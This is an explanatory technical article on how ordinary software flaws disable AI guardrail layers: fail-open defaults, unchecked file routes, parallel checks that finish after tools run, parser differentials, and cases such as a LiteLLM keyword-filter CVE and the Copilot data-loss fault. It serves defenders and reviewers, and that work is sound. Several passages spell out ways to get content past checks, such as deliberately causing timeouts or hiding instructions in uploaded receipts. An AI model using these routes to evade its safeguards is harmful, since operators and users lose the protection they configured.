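# Ordinary software vulnerabilities in AI guardrail and moderation layers

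## What a guardrail layer consists of and how its software can fail

Guardrails are checks outside an AI model that can allow, change or block an input, an output or an action. A company that builds a product on a language model usually puts several around the model. One might block prompts that ask for help with violence, while another keeps the model from deleting files. These guardrails and the code that routes traffic through them make up the product's guardrail layer. Some guardrails contain trained models, but the rest of the layer is conventional software with the usual defects. It can crash, time out, skip or misread traffic, or run an attacker's code, and any of these failures can disable a guardrail even when its trained model works well.

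### One request, from the gateway to the tool

An agent is a model that acts through tools, which are functions that the surrounding program runs when the model calls them. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* explains agents with the example of a customer asking a shop's support assistant to cancel an order.

The customer's message first reaches a gateway, a server between applications and models that forwards requests, holds the access keys and often runs the guardrails. LiteLLM is a widely known open-source gateway. According to LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*, the gateway extracts the text and any images from the request and sends them to the input check. It also sends the definitions of the available tools, the conversation with each message marked as coming from the system or the user, and details of the caller such as user, team and a hash of the access key.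 The check therefore works from an extract that other code has prepared. A setting, off by default, forwards the messages exactly as the client sent them.

The input check returns one of three verdicts: block the request and give a reason, let it through unchanged, or let it through with rewritten text. Rewriting takes the most care for the gateway to carry out, because each rewritten piece must go back to the place it came from. On one of LiteLLM's interfaces, the gateway rejects the request if the number of pieces doesn't match, so that the original text doesn't get through unrewritten. Other products signal a block differently. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the application receives an ordinary HTTP 400 error when a prompt is rejected.

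If the message passes the input check, the model receives it and responds with a tool call, which does not yet cancel the order. The call contains the name of the cancellation function and its arguments as a string of text, in this case the order number.

The output check comes next. LiteLLM sends it the text of the response and the tool call, but not the tool definitions or the structured conversation, so it has less context than the input check had. It can return the same three verdicts. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, "output" covers only the final answer to the user, and the pending tool call needs a separate control.

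That control is the tool-call check, which receives the proposed action and the data the agent wants to send to the tool, and must finish before the tool runs. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio* describes a check at the same point in its pipeline, just after the model initiates a tool request. Besides allowing or blocking a call, a product can pause it. In OpenAI's version of the cancellation example, the program records an interruption instead of running the function, returns a saved state, and resumes from that state once a person has approved or rejected the call.

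Then the function runs and removes the order. Its result goes back to the model, and some products check this tool response first. The model then writes a confirmation, which passes the output check before it reaches the customer.

### The kinds of check

The simplest guardrail is a pattern filter, which has no trained components. It checks text against banned words, regular expressions (compact descriptions of text patterns) or a maximum length. Flowable, which makes workflow software, ranks such rules as the cheapest and fastest of its guardrails because they run inside the same process and call no outside service. LiteLLM's sample code contains a complete pattern filter in two lines, which convert the text to lower case and look for a forbidden word. This is a deny-list, meaning that it refuses listed items and lets everything else through. An allow-list accepts only listed items.

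A classifier is a trained model that labels content. Microsoft's content filter uses neural networks that sort text into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and grade each as safe, low, medium or high in severity. Other classifiers give a yes or no, for instance on whether a prompt is a jailbreak, an attempt to make the model break its rules. Training produces only the step from text to label. Ordinary code fetches the text, calls the classifier, waits for the answer and compares the grade with a threshold that the customer has set. A customer could set the wrong threshold because Microsoft's Foundry documentation is inconsistent. It describes the "low" setting as flagging everything of low severity and above, which would make it the strictest, but labels it the least restrictive. Testing the setting with sample content would show how it behaves.

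Some products use a second language model as a judge. OpenAI's guide shows one that reads messages to a support assistant and reports whether the user wants help with mathematics homework. The judge must answer in a fixed form, with a true-or-false field and its reasoning, and a single line of code blocks the message if the field is "true". If the judge returned no answer, that code would treat the result as "not true" and let the message through. A stricter version would treat a missing answer as an error.

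Command and path rules apply to actions. LiteLLM's sample refuses any tool whose name is on a short list, and any tool call whose file path contains the notation for a parent directory, which could lead the tool outside its intended folder. To find the path, the code must first parse the call's arguments from a string into structured data. If parsing fails, the sample ignores the error and continues to its other rules, so it treats arguments it cannot read as harmless. Developers copy teaching examples like this one, and a short change would fix it by blocking any call whose arguments do not parse.

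Ordinary code enforces the result of every kind of check. According to OpenAI's *Tripwires*, a violation in the company's Guardrails library raises an exception, a signal that interrupts the program, and this blocks the call by default. A developer can suppress the exception, but the application itself then has to read the results and act on them. If it does not, the guardrail still detects violations but does not stop them.

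### Classification errors and software flaws

Guardrails fail in two ways that need different repairs. One is a classification error, in which the check runs on the right text but labels it wrongly. Microsoft's troubleshooting advice for Foundry describes a typical case, where a guardrail blocks legitimate content because the classifier has picked up an edge-case pattern. This is a false positive; the opposite error lets harmful content pass. Correcting these errors involves changing the classifier or its settings. Microsoft suggests trying other severity levels and, if the problem persists, asking its support staff to review the classification.

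When a software flaw causes a guardrail to fail, the quality of its classifier hardly matters. For example, a LiteLLM vulnerability that became public in June 2026 affects a check for banned keywords, and a better list of keywords would not have helped. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797*, administrators believe that their blocklist and content-safety checks are active, "but no input validation actually runs".

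A software flaw can stop a check from running, make it run on something other than what the model or tool will receive, or make it use up its time and memory before it produces a result. At worst, the check executes hostile input as code. In *Re*, a post to a security mailing list, Solar Designer (2026) discusses an advisory about one such case, a "Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM". A sandbox is a confined environment that limits what a program can reach.

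Developers usually measure a guardrail by giving its classifier labelled examples and counting the mistakes. This bypasses the gateway, the extraction code and the enforcement step, so it misses flaws in them. A classifier can score 99% on this test yet receive none of the product's traffic. To find software flaws, developers have to send requests through the whole product and confirm that each check ran, which text it examined and what the product did with the result.

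### Terms for the main flaws

A guardrail is fail-open if traffic proceeds unchecked when the check cannot run, and fail-closed if the product refuses the traffic instead. Microsoft's content filter is fail-open, since requests complete unfiltered when it is down or too slow. LiteLLM's interface for outside guardrails is fail-closed unless an administrator changes the setting. Failing open is an old problem, which MITRE lists as *CWE-636* in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. The entry attributes the practice to a wish to "fail functional" and so save on administration and support, and warns that it gives administrators a false sense of security. The entry also belongs to a category in the OWASP foundation's 2025 Top Ten, a ranking of the most serious web application risks.

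Normalization means converting different spellings of the same text, name or path to one standard form before comparing them. LiteLLM's keyword filter, for example, converts text to lower case. Without this step, a capital letter would be enough to get a listed word past the filter.

A parser differential arises when two programs interpret the same input differently. A guardrail is exposed to this problem because it approves messages that another program will interpret. According to MITRE's *CWE-436*, the entry for the broader class of interpretation conflicts, the problem occurs mainly in proxies, firewalls, antivirus software and other intermediaries. Its examples include virus scanners that missed files because of oddly formed mail headers that some mail programs accepted. By October 2026 the catalogue also had a class specifically for parser differentials, CWE-1471. Ali and Smith explain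 in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* that testing tends to overlook such flaws because each program may appear free of bugs when examined alone.

Denial of service means making a system unavailable to its legitimate users. A guardrail check can sometimes take much longer than usual. LiteLLM can resend a check that has timed out, and each attempt gets the full time limit. With a five-second limit and the maximum of five retries, the six attempts can delay a request by 30 seconds. An attacker who can trigger such delays at will makes a fail-closed product unusable, or gets traffic through unchecked if the product is fail-open.

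### How to read a vulnerability record

Much of the public evidence about such flaws comes from CVE records. A CVE number consists of a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2026-12797, the LiteLLM keyword flaw. Each number should identify a single known vulnerability, but some records bundle several distinct ones. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that the board discussed such records in September and planned to change the relevant "should" in its rules to "must".

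The title of a record often includes the flaw's location. VulDB's *BerriAI litellm Completions banned_keywords.py async_pre_call_hook authorization* (2026) includes the maker, product, component, file and function. VulDB, the vulnerability database that assigned the number, lists a publication date of June 21, 2026, and reports that exploit code was already public.

The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs up to 10. Each score has a vector, a line of abbreviations that records how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and what the impact is, as NVD's *Understanding Vulnerability Detail Pages* explains. The vector is more informative than the score. VulDB scores the LiteLLM flaw 6.3 under CVSS version 3.1, and Red Hat scores it 4.3. Both vectors describe a simple attack that works over a network and needs only low-level access. But VulDB assumes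 a small loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, whereas Red Hat counts only integrity, reasoning that the flaw offers no path to running code or stealing data. Red Hat calls its score preliminary.

The scores differ even more under version 4.0. VulDB gives 5.3, while OSV's *CVE-2026-12797* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives 2.1 for the same vector. This is likely because VulDB reports a base score, while OSV also counts the vector's last element, which marks the known exploit as only a proof of concept. None of these scores reflects what the keyword check was protecting in a particular product. If it was the only barrier in front of a dangerous tool, the flaw could be more serious than a "low" or "medium" label suggests.

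The weakness class, given as a CWE number, identifies the type of mistake. VulDB assigned this flaw CWE-863, incorrect authorization, which is unlikely to suggest a content check that does nothing. A search for guardrail flaws by weakness class alone will miss cases like this one, so it helps to read the descriptions too.

Vulnerability databases differ on which versions have this flaw. VulDB lists versions 1.82.0 to 1.82.5 as affected, but its description reads "up to 1.82.5", and OSV marks all earlier versions as affected too. Neither database lists a fixed version. An operator should assume the wider range and, after upgrading, send a banned keyword through the gateway to see whether the check catches it.

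Until April 15, 2026, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards institute NIST runs, routinely issued its own severity scores for vulnerabilities, even when the submitter had supplied one. After submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST (2026) announced that it would add details only to vulnerabilities that meet its priority criteria and would no longer routinely score those the submitter had already scored. Many records now carry only the submitter's assessment.

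### The questions a reviewer asks

A guardrail layer is easiest to review in a fixed order, because a bad answer to an early question can make later questions pointless.

1. What is covered? In OpenAI's agent software, for example, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, so a second agent's input needs a check of its own.
2. What happens on failure? The reviewer needs an answer for each check and each kind of error, including the unreadable argument and the judge that returns nothing.
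3. Do both sides read the same thing? The text that the check approves should be the text that the model, the tool or the operating system goes on to interpret.
4. What can a check cost? The figure that matters is the longest time and the most memory that one hostile request can consume; the average says little about it.
5. Who can attack the code of the check? Every guardrail handles input from strangers, and the gateway that runs it often holds the keys to the models.
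6. What do the layers add together? Four checks in a row look like four chances to stop an attack. If all four run in one gateway and depend on the same extraction code, a single fault can disable them all, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

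## Finding the traffic that no check sees

A guardrail can only act on traffic that reaches it in time. Vendors leave some routes out of their guardrails on purpose and usually document this, while other gaps come from bugs or a customer's settings. To help a reviewer find these gaps, a coverage table lists every route by which content enters the product, leaves it or triggers an action. For each route, it shows which check inspects the content and when that check finishes.

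The list of routes should come from the product's own code and network settings rather than the guardrail's documentation, since the vendor cannot know which routes the product's developers added. Routes that use different code need separate rows. For example, a check on text typed into the chat can miss the same text in an attached file, even though both may reach the model as identical words.

### A table for the shop's assistant

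Suppose the shop in the earlier example lets customers chat with its assistant, upload receipts and cancel orders. Its developers use the OpenAI Agents SDK, a code library for building agents. The assistant reads receipts with file search, a tool that runs on OpenAI's servers. Model requests and file uploads go through AISIX, a gateway with an open-source edition. The developers set up guardrails in both the SDK and the gateway and kept the default settings. The table below is derived from OpenAI's *Guardrails*, which documents the JavaScript version of the SDK, and AISIX's *Guardrail Behavior*.

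| Route | Check that reads it | When the check finishes | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's chat message | SDK input guardrail; gateway input check | SDK: while the agent is already working. Gateway: before the model receives the message | A rule that exists only in the SDK may act too late |
| Uploaded receipt | None | Never | The file leaves the gateway unread |
| Receipt text that file search gives the model | None documented | Never | Instructions hidden in a receipt can reach the model |
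| Order cancellation | SDK tool guardrail, if the developers attached one | Before the function runs | Every new tool needs its own guardrail |
| Result of the cancellation | SDK tool guardrail; gateway input check on the next request | Before the model reads the result | The cancellation has already happened |
| Handover to a second agent | Gateway input check | Before the second agent's model receives the request | The SDK input guardrail does not run |
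| Final answer | SDK output guardrail; gateway output check | SDK: after the agent has finished. Gateway: before the customer sees the text | The SDK guardrail may act too late if the shop streams its answers |

Together, the two receipt rows show an unguarded path. The gateway forwards the upload without inspecting it, and no tool guardrail runs when file search passes the text on. A customer's file can therefore reach the model unchecked, even though the product has guardrails at every stage of the chat. AISIX's developers advise screening uploads before they reach the gateway. For the shop, this means extracting the text from each receipt and checking it first.

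### What the vendors' guardrails leave out

AISIX doesn't run guardrails on requests to upload, list, look up, download or delete files, and no guardrail setting changes this. The gateway's usage records leave the guardrail fields empty for these requests without marking the check as missing, so an administrator who has attached a strict guardrail to the whole environment sees nothing wrong. AISIX does scan the requests that start batch and fine-tuning jobs. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, this is because those requests are structured data, whereas an upload is a blob.

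Several other routes, including image, video and speech generation, have a check on input but not on output. In live sessions, AISIX checks text but relays binary data without checking it. It also ignores the reasoning that a model generates before its answer. Earlier versions happened to scan this reasoning on three paths, so a rule that used to block certain responses may let them through after an upgrade. An entry in the coverage table applies only to the software version that the reviewer examined, so the table should record that version.

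A customer's own settings can open further gaps. An AISIX guardrail applies only where an administrator has attached it, for instance to a model, a team or an access key. If someone deletes a model, the guardrail's attachment to it disappears too, and the guardrail may then inspect nothing. AISIX treats this as a valid state and logs a single warning. A guardrail attached only to a model also never inspects tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Those calls need their own attachment or one that covers the whole environment.

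Routing can have the same effect. AISIX lets administrators group several models and chooses one for each request. If a keyword filter is attached to only one model in the group, requests addressed to the group skip the filter, even when the gateway sends them to that model. An administrator who sets up a group to spread the load could therefore switch off a guardrail without changing its settings.

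Another setting controls how much of a conversation the input check reads. By default it reads every message. Coding assistants and similar programs resend the whole conversation with each request, so one old message that matches a rule blocks every later request in the session. An administrator can restrict the check to the latest turn, but the gateway still forwards the older messages to the model. This is reasonable if the gateway checked those messages when they were new. AISIX's developers advise against it if the guardrail has to remove personal data from the entire conversation.

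The Agents SDK ties its guardrails to particular agents and tools. Input guardrails run only for the first agent, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. Tool guardrails apply to functions that developers define, but not to tools on OpenAI's servers, such as web search and file search, or to the built-in tools that operate a computer, run shell commands and edit files. The Python version's documentation page, also called *Guardrails*, adds that tool guardrails don't apply to handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another.

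So the SDK's tool guardrails don't cover the tools that can do the most damage, such as the shell. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. A developer could do this by wrapping the shell in a custom function, which a tool guardrail can then check. Pauses for human approval cover more than the agent-level guardrails because they also work after a handoff or inside a nested agent.

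Even a guardrail at the right point may not check for every kind of problem. As of October 2025, OpenAI's separate Guardrails library checked only for prompt injection (instructions planted in content that the model reads) before and after each tool call. Its checks for personal data and jailbreaks ran at the agent's input and output. A sample design from Amazon Web Services instead has three checkpoints, for the user's message, the tool's parameters and the tool's result. If a product has several policies, its table needs to name the policy in each cell, because "guardrail present" could mean any of them.

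If the shop moved its model to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, it would have to fill in the table again. Azure's content filter doesn't apply to audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. The chat model's filter would check a transcript that the shop submitted as a chat message, but not one that the shop displayed or stored directly. Microsoft describes its detection of personal information as a check on the model's responses, which suggests that it won't catch such information in a customer's prompt.

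The filter may not read a whole chat request either. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, as of October 2024 Azure checked the latest user message for its four categories of harmful content and, optionally, for jailbreaks. In an ordinary chat, each user message is the latest one when it is sent, so the filter checks them all. But if an application accepts the conversation history from the user's browser, the older messages could be text that no filter has checked. Storing the history on the server avoids this. Microsoft's overview from April 2026 does not repeat the rule about the latest message, so an Azure customer who depends on which messages the filter reads should test it.

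Azure can check the documents in a prompt for planted instructions only if the application marks where each document begins and ends. The application should also escape the contents, which means replacing special characters with codes so that the safety system can parse the document correctly. Microsoft says detection improves when the system can tell the parts of a prompt apart. The 2026 overview still lists document formatting as a requirement for this check, so an application that pastes an email into its prompt without marking it can have the check switched on and get no protection from it. The 2024 text lists no other check for marked documents, so Azure may not filter them for violent or hateful content.

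### Checks that finish too late

By default, the Agents SDK starts the input guardrail and the agent at the same time. This shortens the customer's wait when the guardrail approves the message. If the guardrail rejects it, the agent may already have used tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge, and may have run tools. Stopping the agent then does not undo what those tools did, such as cancelling an order.

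In March 2025, a developer raised this problem in *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete* (rach, 2025), using the example of a guardrail against deleting files. An agent that can manage a file system may delete a file before the guardrail finishes its check. An OpenAI maintainer closed the proposed change, replying that the behaviour was intended and that running the agent and guardrail in parallel was much faster. The SDK has since gained a setting that makes the agent wait for the guardrail. OpenAI recommends this setting when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel checks when low latency matters more.

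*Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, by adeelmc, described behavior in mid-2025 that was harder to defend. In version 0.1.0 of the Python SDK, the guardrail detected a forbidden message and correctly raised its exception, but OpenAI's log of the run showed that the agent still called tools afterward. An application that caught the exception and told the customer "request blocked" would have been wrong.

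OpenAI has since released fixes for this behaviour. Since version 0.8.0, released in about February 2026, the Python SDK has cancelled the model's task when a parallel input guardrail trips. Version 0.14.1, from about April, also stops tools from running in streamed sessions once the SDK detects that a guardrail has tripped. The release notes do not cite adeelmc's report, but the changes match what it describes. In the JavaScript version, OpenAI made non-streamed runs wait for parallel input guardrails before completing a turn. The Python SDK had reached version 0.26.0 by November 24, 2026, so an up-to-date installation contains both Python fixes.

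These fixes deal with tools that run after the verdict. With parallel checking, a tool can still finish before the verdict; this is normal behavior, and OpenAI's documentation still includes a warning about it. For a guardrail meant to prevent an action, a reviewer should accept only two entries in the timing column: the agent waits for the input guardrail, or a separate check on the tool call finishes before the tool runs. Parallel checking is fine for an assistant that only answers questions, where a late verdict wastes a few tokens.

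Streaming raises the same issue for the model's output. Most chat products display an answer while the model is still writing it, so that the customer doesn't stare at an empty screen. Azure sends each segment to the customer as the model completes it, and stops the stream when the filter detects harmful content. By then the customer may have read the beginning of the rejected answer. Without streaming, Azure normally returns nothing from a rejected answer, although in rare cases part of a long one can get through.

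AISIX holds back a streamed answer if a guardrail that can block covers the output. Depending on the guardrail, the gateway collects the full response or checks it in successive windows, which also lets it catch a forbidden phrase split between two pieces of the stream. The customer therefore waits longer for the first words. In monitor mode, which records violations without blocking them, AISIX forwards the stream immediately and runs the checks at the end. Administrators use this mode to tune a new guardrail on real traffic. If they forget to switch it to blocking mode, the guardrail will appear to work in the records even though it has never blocked anything.

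A gateway can hold back an answer for scanning and still not scan all of it. On two of its interfaces, AISIX releases a piece of the stream unscanned if it is valid data of a type the gateway doesn't recognize. The developers chose this deliberately, because model providers can add new types and a stricter gateway would cut off legitimate responses. This makes sense for a general-purpose product with many customers. A customer with stricter needs might prefer to lose some responses, but has to know about the exception to make that choice.

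### The Copilot data-loss fault

Documentation describes what a vendor intended to cover, but a bug can leave part of that uncovered. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and files, summarized confidential emails it should have ignored. Companies can give a message a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" and write a data-loss-prevention rule that keeps Copilot from processing anything with that label. According to the service advisory in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), the rule failed because a "code issue" allowed Copilot to pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected.

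Microsoft issued the advisory on February 3. According to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, which draws on Microsoft's alerts, the company found the cause and began deploying a patch within three hours of logging the fault. A week later, it dated the problem back to January 21. Office365ITPros says customers first reported it that day, but The Stack considers it unclear whether the date refers to those reports or to an update that broke the rule. If customers were first to notice, the fault may be older. On February 19, Microsoft was still watching the fix spread to the remaining systems and expected to complete the repair by its next update. It later told The Stack that it had deployed a configuration update worldwide for enterprise customers.

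Microsoft also said that the emails were ones the user had written, in the Drafts and Sent Items folders of Outlook's desktop program, and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see. The company did not answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organizations. Even by Microsoft's account, a control that customers had configured correctly failed in two common folders for nearly two weeks before the company logged the fault, and kept failing until the fix arrived.

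A coverage table with a single row for "email" would have marked this route as covered. A row for each folder would have been more useful, provided that someone tested them all. Outsiders couldn't see that Copilot's code treated the folders differently, but they could have put a labelled message in each and asked Copilot about it. Office365ITPros makes a similar point about Microsoft's own testing, noting that confidential messages naturally end up in Sent Items and that the folder looks easy to test.

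### Sending marked content down every route

To confirm a coverage table, the reviewer sends harmless marked content down every route in it. The reviewer makes up a phrase that never occurs in normal use, sets every guardrail to block it, then types it into the chat, uploads it in a file, places it in a tool's arguments and has a test tool return it. Using a different phrase for each route makes the logs easier to follow. If a phrase reaches the model, the tool or the customer's screen, its route has a gap.

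The reviewer should look for the phrase at its destination rather than rely on the guardrail's records. In AISIX, an empty guardrail field on a file request means that no check ran, but an administrator could easily take it to mean that a check ran and found nothing.

To test timing, the reviewer can give the agent a dummy tool that only records when it ran. This will show whether the agent can act before the guardrail's verdict. For streamed answers, the reviewer can save everything the customer's program received before the block. One run may miss the problem, because a fast guardrail will often finish first. Adding an artificial delay to the guardrail in a test environment makes the problem visible every time.

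Some classifiers don't accept custom phrases. Azure can return annotations that grade severity in each category even when the content is safe, so a harmless message is enough to show that the classifier ran. Annotations don't show which parts of the request the classifier checked. A custom blocklist can help show which parts were checked, but only by the blocklist itself, since the classifier may check a different part of the same request.

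A test also needs a comparison. In *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, Bertram (2026) asks Copilot about a confidential file before the data-loss rule exists and again, with the same prompt, once the rule is in force. Without the earlier answer, a failure to answer might only mean that Copilot never found the file. The tutorial also covers what still leaks with the rule in place, including citations and files that a user uploads with a prompt, each of which should have its own row. Office365ITPros tested the February repair with a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content, which confirmed that the search worked and the rule applied. The fix had already reached the author's system by then, so the test provides no evidence about the original fault.

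The test should also include unmarked messages, which should get through. As of March 2026, a sample in OpenAI's JavaScript documentation had its condition reversed, so it blocked a message when the judge model classified it as *not* about mathematics homework. A guardrail copied from that sample would block ordinary customers and let homework messages through. A reviewer who sent only one message and saw it blocked might have concluded that the check worked.

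The test has to run again after every upgrade and every change to the routing. In AISIX, a guardrail attached to a wildcard name covers all models that match it. If an administrator later adds one of those models under its exact name, requests to that model skip the guardrail, even though nobody has edited or removed it.

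## Deciding what happens when a check cannot run

A check that covers the right traffic and starts in time can still return no verdict, for instance because its server is down. The product then either lets the content through (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed). If nobody has decided which it should do, the outcome depends on how a programmer happened to handle errors.

### Why a check returns no verdict

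*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a check that looks for confidential data in prompts to coding assistants. The check blocks the prompt after any of four failures: the classifier misses its time limit (ten seconds by default), the service is unreachable or rejects the login, the reply isn't valid structured data, or the reply contains an unsupported decision. Few products treat all failures the same way, and the failures do differ in how long they last, how many requests they affect and whether the sender can cause them.

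An unreachable service affects every request, regardless of its content. If the product fails open, it has no guardrail until someone restores the service. A timeout can be part of the same outage, but a single request can also cause one, because long or awkward text takes longer to check. The sender therefore has some control over timeouts.

A bad configuration lasts until someone corrects it. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library gives the example of an invalid model name, which would make the check fail on every request. By default, the application would then continue as if the check had found no violation. It is better for the program to catch this at startup by running each check on a test message before accepting traffic. Google treats some configuration errors differently from outages. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*,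 the platform skips Google's screening service, Model Armor, when the service is unreachable or has an internal error. In blocking mode, the platform still reports permission and quota problems, which a customer can fix.

When a reply is malformed, the service is running but its answer isn't a verdict. If the check is a language model, the text it examines can influence the form of its reply, so the sender may have some control over this failure too. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, which covers a check from the security company Gray Swan, defines a usable reply as a JSON object that reports no error and contains a violation score between 0 and 1. LiteLLM treats anything else as a failed check, including a score written as text and the value NaN ("not a number"). Rejecting NaN matters because most programming languages treat NaN >= 0.5 as false, so code that only checked whether the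 score was at least 0.5 would let the message through.

A check may also receive content that the gateway can't read. AISIX, the gateway in the shop example, treats this as a separate cause from a service that doesn't answer, but uses the same setting for both. Earlier versions ignored that setting for keyword and personal-data checks, which call no outside service. *Guardrail Behavior* therefore warns administrators who once set such a check to "open" that it will stop refusing requests it can't read after an upgrade, even though nobody has changed its configuration.

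Each cause tends to have its own path through the code, so a reviewer has to follow every path, not just confirm that a check exists. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places in 40 open-source agent systems where a program calls a language model and acts on the reply. One system, Codewhale, checks whether a reply contains code before running it, but not whether anyone approved running it. Of the 496 places, 82% had checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every requirement the researchers derived for them.

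### What products do by default

Defaults can differ within a single gateway, so an administrator who knows how one check behaves can't assume that another behaves the same way. In LiteLLM, the Gray Swan check fails open by default, while the Vigil Guard check, from another vendor, fails closed.

Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails* describes a third vendor's check, which has two failure settings with opposite defaults. By default, LiteLLM refuses a request if it can't reach Fiddler's service. If the service is reachable but the detector inside it times out or crashes, Fiddler returns an ordinary success response and the request proceeds. LiteLLM can't distinguish this response from a clean result, so setting the gateway to fail closed isn't enough. Fiddler keeps the fail-open default for backward compatibility and recommends setting both to fail closed where security matters.

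Another gateway, made by LangWatch, refuses requests by default when a check can't run. The one exception, according to its *Guardrails* documentation, is that checks on individual pieces of a streamed answer always fail open, so that a slow check never holds up the stream. The gateway waits five seconds for a check on a whole request or response, but only 50 milliseconds for a check on a piece of a stream. The classifier described in Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* (August 2026) typically adds about 500 milliseconds per request. A classifier that slow would miss LangWatch's 50-millisecond limit on nearly every piece, and the customer would read an unchecked answer.

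TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* describes three strategies. "Enforce" blocks both violations and requests that the check couldn't examine. "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks only violations, and "Audit" blocks nothing. TrueFoundry suggests starting a new guardrail in Audit, moving to Enforce But Ignore On Error once the results look right, and using Enforce for strict compliance.

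| Product | When the check cannot run | Visible sign | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Azure content filter | Request proceeds | Error object inside a normal response | April 2026 |
| OpenAI: Guardrails library | Request proceeds | Result reads "not triggered" | February 2026 |
| LiteLLM with Gray Swan | Request proceeds | Failure status in the log | December 2026 |
| LiteLLM with Vigil Guard | Request refused | Error to the application | Undated |
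| Fiddler | Refused if the service is unreachable; proceeds if the detector fails | Error in the first case, log entry in the second | Undated (for LiteLLM 1.88.0 and later) |
| LangWatch: *Guardrails* | Refused, except for pieces of a stream | Error code, or a mark in the trace | November 2026 |
| TrueFoundry | Refused under Enforce; proceeds under the other two strategies | Entry in the request trace | November 2026 |
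| Google Cloud: Model Armor with Gemini | Request proceeds | Logs, if the customer has enabled them | Undated |
| AISIX: *Guardrail Behavior* | Request refused | Error to the application | Undated (for version 0.11.0 and later) |

When a product fails open but indicates that its check did not run, the application can still block the response. Azure returns HTTP status 200, the normal code for success, whether or not the filter ran, so Microsoft advises developers to look for the error object in the response. If the application finds one, it can withhold the answer and decline to run any tool call in it. The model has already processed the prompt by then, but nothing has reached the customer or the order system.

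OpenAI's library makes this harder because it also returns "not triggered" for a harmless message. Mend's *Error handling* describes a guardrail library with the same default and setting name, but that library's results include a separate field for checks that failed to execute. Developers using OpenAI's library can make a similar distinction by turning on its strict mode, which raises an exception when a check fails to execute.

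OpenAI calls its default, which keeps the application running without the guardrail, "fail-safe". In engineering, the term usually describes equipment that enters its least dangerous state when it breaks, such as a train whose brakes engage when they lose air pressure. From a security point of view, OpenAI's default does the reverse. Mend uses the term as OpenAI does, but *Countermind* (2025), which proposes a security architecture for language models, uses it to mean fail-closed. "Open" and "closed" can also be ambiguous. In Nokia's *Bypass modes*, which covers network equipment, "fail to open" means that the system drops the traffic, perhaps by analogy with an open electrical circuit. A design document is clearer if it describes the behavior instead of using these labels, for example "if the classifier times out, the customer gets an error and the model receives nothing".

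### How many requests a failure affects

Suppose a product handles one million requests a day and its check is available 99.9% of the time. The check cannot run on about 1,000 requests a day. A fail-open product passes those requests unchecked, and a fail-closed product refuses them.

Adding fail-closed checks can increase the number of requests refused because of outages. If a product receives a million requests a day and runs three such checks in series, each working 99.9% of the time and failing independently, all three work for 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.7%, of requests. The product then refuses about 3,000 requests a day. If all three checks run on the same server and always fail together, it refuses about 1,000, the same as with one check.

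These figures are averages, and real failures come in clusters. An availability of 99.9% allows nearly nine hours of downtime a year. If those hours all fall on one day, a fail-open product passes about 365,000 requests in a row unchecked. Clustering also makes retries less effective. A single retry would cut the daily total from 1,000 to about one if failures struck requests at random, but during an outage the retry fails too.

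The fail-open figure also assumes that chance determines which requests go unchecked. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the 1,000 requests that go unchecked each day will include a harmful one about every ten days. But an attacker who can make the check fail could get almost all of their requests through. A hundred deliberate failures a day would lower availability only from 99.9% to 99.89%.

Overloading a guardrail is an obvious way to make it fail. According to tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, teams often give the guardrail only a fraction of the main model's capacity, so it is the first part to saturate when traffic surges. Some security products fail open when overloaded. The web firewall described in open-appsec's *Setup Behavior Upon Failure*, for example, lets traffic through by default under load or after errors.

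A cap on how much text a check examines can have a similar effect, and so can a limit on how many subcommands it checks, like the one the coding agent Claude Code had. By default, Fiddler scans only the first 50,000 characters of the messages in a request, though it always blocks tool-call arguments beyond the cap. If the detector is set to fail closed, Fiddler blocks the over-long messages too.

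### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019 because of a fault in the data for a classifier. The classifier looks for bots rather than harmful prompts, but like a guardrail, it sits in the path of every request. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed post-mortem the same day.

The classifier gives each request a score that site owners can use to block bots. It reads a file listing the traits, or features, it should consider, which Cloudflare regenerated every five minutes. At 11:05 UTC, a change to database permissions caused the query behind the file to return duplicate rows. The classifier normally used about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed the file past 200, the most the software had reserved memory for.

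Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its proxy, the program that handles their traffic. In the new version, the code that read the file did not handle the error, so the program crashed and visitors saw error pages. The old version kept running but gave all traffic a score of zero. Sites there that used the score to block bots would have turned away many legitimate visitors, while other sites there were unaffected.

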